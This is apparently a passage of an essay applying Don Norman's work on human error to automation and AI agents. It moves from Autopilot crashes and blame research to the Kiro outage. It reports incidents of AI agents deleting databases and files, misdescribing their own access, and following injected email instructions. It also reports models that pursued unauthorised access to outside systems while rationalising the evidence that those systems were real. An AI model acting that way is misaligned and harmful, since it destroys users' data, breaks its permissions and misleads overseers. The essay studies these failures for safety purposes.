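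One fatal crash closely fits Norman's description. A Tesla driver had used the company's Autopilot system regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes before the car drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The case shows that a driver can stop supervising even while the car keeps sending warnings, but one crash isn't enough to judge how many drivers do this.

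### Supervising AI agents

That crash is one of 695 incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) to find out how interactions between people and AI agents fail. An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person, for example by changing files or running commands. The researchers searched two public databases containing 3,754 records, checked 950 possible cases against their sources and excluded 255. They derived 12 types of failure from the incidents, such as "limited visibility" and "no timely intervention". Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the cases and largely agreed.

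All 12 types occurred both when people were involved at every step and when the system worked mostly alone, but more autonomy changed the form of the failure. In 60 incidents, people could see that something was wrong but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. Three-quarters of the 152 cases in which an error went unnoticed involved low autonomy. In one of these, a consultancy's report contained invented references. The counts come from public reports, so they don't show how often agents fail. The definition of an agent is also broad enough to include chatbots and voice assistants.

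A common safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts, but this often fails. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests for permission. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But when Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

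Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them less careful, although they knew they were being evaluated. Even so, it would be hard to attribute a failure rate of 86% to these factors alone. Like the pilots, the testers had the information in front of them. Norman's theory of slips would also predict the decline over a session, if approving has become a routine that people carry out without attention.

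The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, which suggests that they engage more with a few large decisions than with hundreds of small ones. Norman wanted to divide the work in cars this way, with drivers making the large decisions and the car handling the small ones. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another, so the figure doesn't measure how well they catch errors.

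Evidence from real projects is more ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by people in the same projects did not rise. The researchers favour the explanation that reviewers had become less careful, but they had no measure of the code's quality. Better code from the agents would also have led to more approvals and fewer comments. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), suggests the change in behaviour may be too small to show up in simple measures of the reviewers' wording.

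Experienced users also supervise differently. According to Anthropic figures in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of the agent's steps. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That may be sensible, but it depends on users noticing the problem in time to stop it.

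### Can an agent be the talking first officer?

An agent that can describe its work in ordinary language has an ability Norman thought no machine had in 1989. It can comment on situations its designers never anticipated, and the user can ask it questions. That removes one of the main obstacles he identified, but the incidents collected by Wang and colleagues reveal others.

One reason is that people can learn of an error too late to stop it. Norman's first officer would have spoken up while the problem was developing, when the captain could still act. By contrast, a coding agent working on a routine task deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds, and afterwards wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Another agent was asked to tidy a computer desktop, and the user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family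 photographs had gone.

An agent's description can also be wrong. Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Sometimes an agent gives no sign that it has detected an error. One wrote a security check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones, and more than 170 applications went out with the flaw. The first officer in Norman's example needs to notice that something is unusual, even if he doesn't know what is wrong with the aircraft. Fluent language doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice, and if it does, its remark may be lost in a long, confident account of routine work.

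Agents therefore only partly meet Norman's demand. They can supply the conversation he wanted, but a useful warning also has to be accurate, come early and stand out from everything else the agent writes. When an action takes seconds and can't be undone, commentary will come too late unless the agent has to stop and wait.

Norman's recent advice on AI is "trust but verify". In an August 2024 interview for Product Powwow's *Don Norman*, he described asking Microsoft Word to shorten a speech. It cut some passages he thought important, but he could fix this because he was "still in charge". Checking the result was easy because he had written the original and had plenty of time. Verifying hundreds of commands during other work is much closer to the monitoring he had said people cannot do. When the interviewer raised the Tesla drivers who trusted Autopilot too much, Norman replied that misplaced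 trust was a general fact of life and didn't come from AI.

He went further in an undated interview, Imminent's *Imagination Power*, saying of AI systems, "They are not tools: they will be collaborators." He expects people and AI systems to do things together that neither could do alone. But he wants an end to the "mad rush" to build bigger and more expensive systems, and said "we must slow down" to make sure they become good collaborators. He compared the task to breeding dogs for useful behaviour over many generations.

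## Who is to blame when an automated or AI system fails?

When a supervisor fails to catch a machine's error, investigators can usually name something that person should have done, as the NTSB did with the captain of Flight 006. In *Human Error? No, Bad Design*, an essay about a New York ferry crash, Norman agrees that human error causes accidents but wants investigators to find out what caused the error. He argues that in most cases the cause was badly designed equipment or procedures. Blaming the last person involved leaves that cause in place, and sooner or later somebody else makes the same error.

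A ferry rammed a pier in January 2013, injuring 80 people, four of them seriously. The captain had earlier taken the controls out of their normal mode because of an unexpected vibration. While docking, he made a mode error, believing the controls were in normal mode. Norman thought the controls indicated their mode too subtly. The ferry's managers also lacked proper safety procedures, and a similar accident had happened a few years before.

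Norman said the *New York Times* headline "Captain and Design Faulted in East River Ferry Crash" was wrong. He praised Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, for comparing accidents to a fraying rope in which the last strand to break gets the blame. But Hersman also said that the captain made the final error, so the headline fairly summarized her findings. Norman's real objection seems to be that the headline gave the captain and the design equal weight.

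His claim is also broader than the essay's title suggests, because "procedures" can include training, staffing and management. Almost every workplace has a procedure that somebody could have improved, which makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test.

### Reporting errors without punishment

In his 1990 commentary, Norman wanted to drop the term "human error". He was struck by what happened to the controller who sent the faulty command to Phobos 1. The man tracked down the error himself but had no part in operating the spacecraft afterward. The account in *Science* reported what happened to him but didn't mention the people who had designed the command language.

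Norman's alternative was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. A pilot who makes or witnesses an error sends in a description of it. NASA's investigators may phone to check the details. They then return the part of the form that identifies the sender and remove any other identifying details from the report. NASA has no power to regulate airlines, and the sender's supervisors never see the report. According to Norman, the nuclear industry's reports were less reliable because they passed through plant management, which had reasons to tidy them up or think badly of the sender.

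Confidential reports can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone. But like Norman's own collection of slips, they can't show how common an error is. They also don't give anyone a way to deal with a dangerous pilot.

### Is bad design usually the cause?

Norman's main statistic, that people blame over 90% of industrial accidents on human error, doesn't support his claim that design is to blame. He wrote that a figure so high should make everyone suspect another cause. In *Technology Forces Us To Do Things We're Bad At*, Norman (2017) gave a similar figure for car accidents and pointed out that blaming people for an accident doesn't show that they caused it. That is true, but the figure can't show that design caused it either. People operate, maintain or supervise nearly every system, so investigators will find somebody's error in most accidents whether the design is good or bad.

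Better evidence comes from giving similar people different designs for the same task, as Sellen and her colleagues did with their pedals. Norman offers no such comparison for accidents in general, so "most" is his own judgement.

Another difficulty is that designers are people too. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) begins with a parable about an operator who enters the wrong number and blows up his machine. Some "enlightened people" blame the managers and designers instead. They don't know how to respond when the designers say they followed the rules of their profession and others point to deadlines, budgets and the critics' benefit of hindsight.

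Design is often the best place to start repairs, because a designer has time to test a change and one change can protect every later operator. That is a reason to fix the design, but blaming the designer requires more, such as evidence that the danger was foreseeable. In the ferry accident it probably was, since Norman had published his rule about displaying modes 30 years earlier and a similar accident had already happened.

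Norman's argument is weakest for people who knowingly take risks. The threat of punishment does little to prevent slips, because nobody chooses to make them, but it might deter someone from deliberately ignoring a rule. James Reason, who had separated violations from errors, later promoted a compromise known as a "just culture", in which employers don't punish honest errors but do hold people to account for recklessness. One test is whether somebody with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation, in which case replacing the person won't help.

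Critics may also worry that if "the system" is at fault, nobody will be held responsible. Norman later avoided this problem by blaming different people, writing in 2017 that accidents attributed to distraction are the fault of those who "designed, implemented, and deployed" the technology. That is hard to reconcile with his 1990 advice to stop looking for someone to blame. A better answer appears in the commentary itself, which mentions that American law bars courts from using the NTSB's reports to determine culpability. Its investigators can therefore look for causes while a court decides separately who should pay.

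Whether the term "human error" is still useful depends on what people use it for. In *State of science*, Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) reviewed about 60 years of research on human error and concluded that the field should shift its focus from individual errors to the failure of whole systems. They acknowledge that the idea has been useful, partly because outsiders easily understand it. But that simplicity also lets investigators, journalists and courts stop looking for causes once they have found a person who erred. Narrower terms are easier to defend. Calling the ferry captain's act a mode error helps a designer see what to change, without settling whether the captain deserved punishment.

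### How people assign blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, tested how people divide blame between a person and a machine. Participants read about an invented crash in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the first one's errors. In some versions the person drove and the machine monitored, and in others they swapped roles. Participants mainly blamed the human or the machine if only that one had erred, but when both had erred, they blamed the human more than the machine.

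| What participants read | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 |
| Short descriptions, second experiment | 382 | 17.5 |
| A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| Realistic newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The gap arises because people hold a machine less responsible when a human is also involved. In the first experiment, a machine that was the main driver scored 57.2 for blame and causal responsibility when a person monitored it and 68 when another machine did, even though it had done the same thing in both cases.

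Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient on carmakers. The effect was in the same direction in all five experiments, but its size varied greatly and was smallest in the sample most like the American public. A difference of 2.6 points is a weak basis for predicting what a jury will do after hearing weeks of evidence about a real death.

In a later study, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found that people blamed drivers even for crashes they couldn't reasonably have avoided. By contrast, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study in which participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible for crashes caused by automated cars than for those caused by human drivers. This doesn't contradict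 Awad and colleagues, because the cited study compares two kinds of car, not a person and a machine sharing control of one.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

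One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Workers had also failed to reopen another valve after a test two days earlier. They had broken the rules on instructions from managers, who told them to cut corners when carrying out and recording such tests.

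Newspapers blamed human error for the Three Mile Island accident, and a presidential commission wrote that it would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation when they had the wrong information. Her argument is convincing in this case, but harder to apply when people disagree about how much control the operator had.

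### A jury divides the fault

*Benavides v. Tesla* is one such case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He was bending down to look for it when the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

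Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" exaggerated what the system could do. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled.

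The jury held both McGee and Tesla responsible, but gave the driver about twice the company's share of the blame. McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he could have left the phone on the floor. Norman's argument about partial automation still applies to his case, because the designers could have expected drivers to look away, so Tesla shares the blame with him.

When Tesla and a driver share the fault for a crash, how much Tesla pays depends on who is suing. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, not a bystander. According to Marquette University Law School, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing under the rules in most American states. Tesla could therefore have avoided paying damages for the same design, even with the same division of fault.

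A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has also asked the court to overturn the verdict, lists the appeal as pending.

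### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working after engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. The *Financial Times* reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

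Amazon rejected this account and attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or without one. It called AI's involvement a coincidence. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and users decide which actions it can take.

Amazon also disputed the scale of the outage. In the full statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it said the outage affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about it. It denied a report that a second AI-related incident had affected AWS. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had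 deleted the environment.

Both accounts can be largely true. Excessive permissions would explain how the agent was able to make the deletion, but not why it chose to. An engineer with the same permissions might have made a smaller change. Amazon is right that a person could have caused the same damage, but no public evidence shows whether a person would have.

"User error" is also an odd name for misconfigured access controls, because it suggests a mistake the engineer made while using Kiro, such as approving a command without reading it. Amazon's explanation concerned permissions, and it never identified who set them. In Norman's terms, misconfigured permissions are a fault in the equipment or procedures. Blaming either the "user" or the "AI" leaves out the people who decided to give an agent an engineer's full powers and to let one person authorise its work.

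Amazon responded to the outage by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, and the *Financial Times* reported that it also trained staff. Adding a safeguard doesn't prove that its absence caused the outage, and Amazon said it was simply learning from experience. But peer review was a sensible remedy whichever account is right, because a second reviewer would protect against a careless engineer, excessive permissions and a bad decision by the agent. One senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Engadget reported that managers had also set a target for 80% of developers to use Kiro every week. That may have pressured engineers to hand over more work, although nobody has shown that it contributed to this outage.

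### When the agent makes the error

Norman wrote about people who misuse machines or fail to supervise them, but an agent can also make an error of its own. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation to such cases. They divide the causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions.
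- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request, excessive access to tools or a web page with malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent does with its information. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, make a bad decision or carry out a good one badly.

The agent's cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but Ezell and colleagues say it arises from the other two groups of causes. Norman takes a very similar view of the ferry captain. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe observable behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

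To find these causes, investigators need the agent's logs, the instructions it received, its permissions and details of the tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack this information. In one case, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Public information didn't show whether Copilot had failed to recognise the email's hidden instructions as malicious or had recognised them and followed them anyway. Outsiders can't settle the argument about Kiro because the same kind of information is missing.

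Aviation's reporting system relies on pilots volunteering what they did. An AI agent's developer may already have a full record of what the agent did, but it has little incentive to publish anything embarrassing. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep detailed logs and show them to investigators on request.

Norman's argument needs one change before it can apply to AI agents. He tells designers to accept human weaknesses and work around them, because nobody can redesign people. But developers can change an agent through training. A bad decision by an agent may therefore itself be a design fault, which needs fixing in the agent as well as in its surroundings.

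In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation.

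Anthropic changed its mind after later analysis. Researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had not acted as they should. It also admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

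These findings come from Anthropic, the company that trained the models. But the revised conclusion is less flattering to Anthropic than the original one, which makes it more credible, and the company has commissioned an independent investigation from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The experiments also provide evidence that investigators of human error rarely have. In the Hawaii case, for example, nobody could rerun the event with a different recording to see whether the employee still sent the alert.

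Norman warned that investigators stop too early when they find a person to blame. Here, the faulty set-up nearly ended the investigation too early, because it seemed to explain everything. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But if its engineers had fixed only the internet connection, the models would have been just as reckless the next time a safeguard failed.
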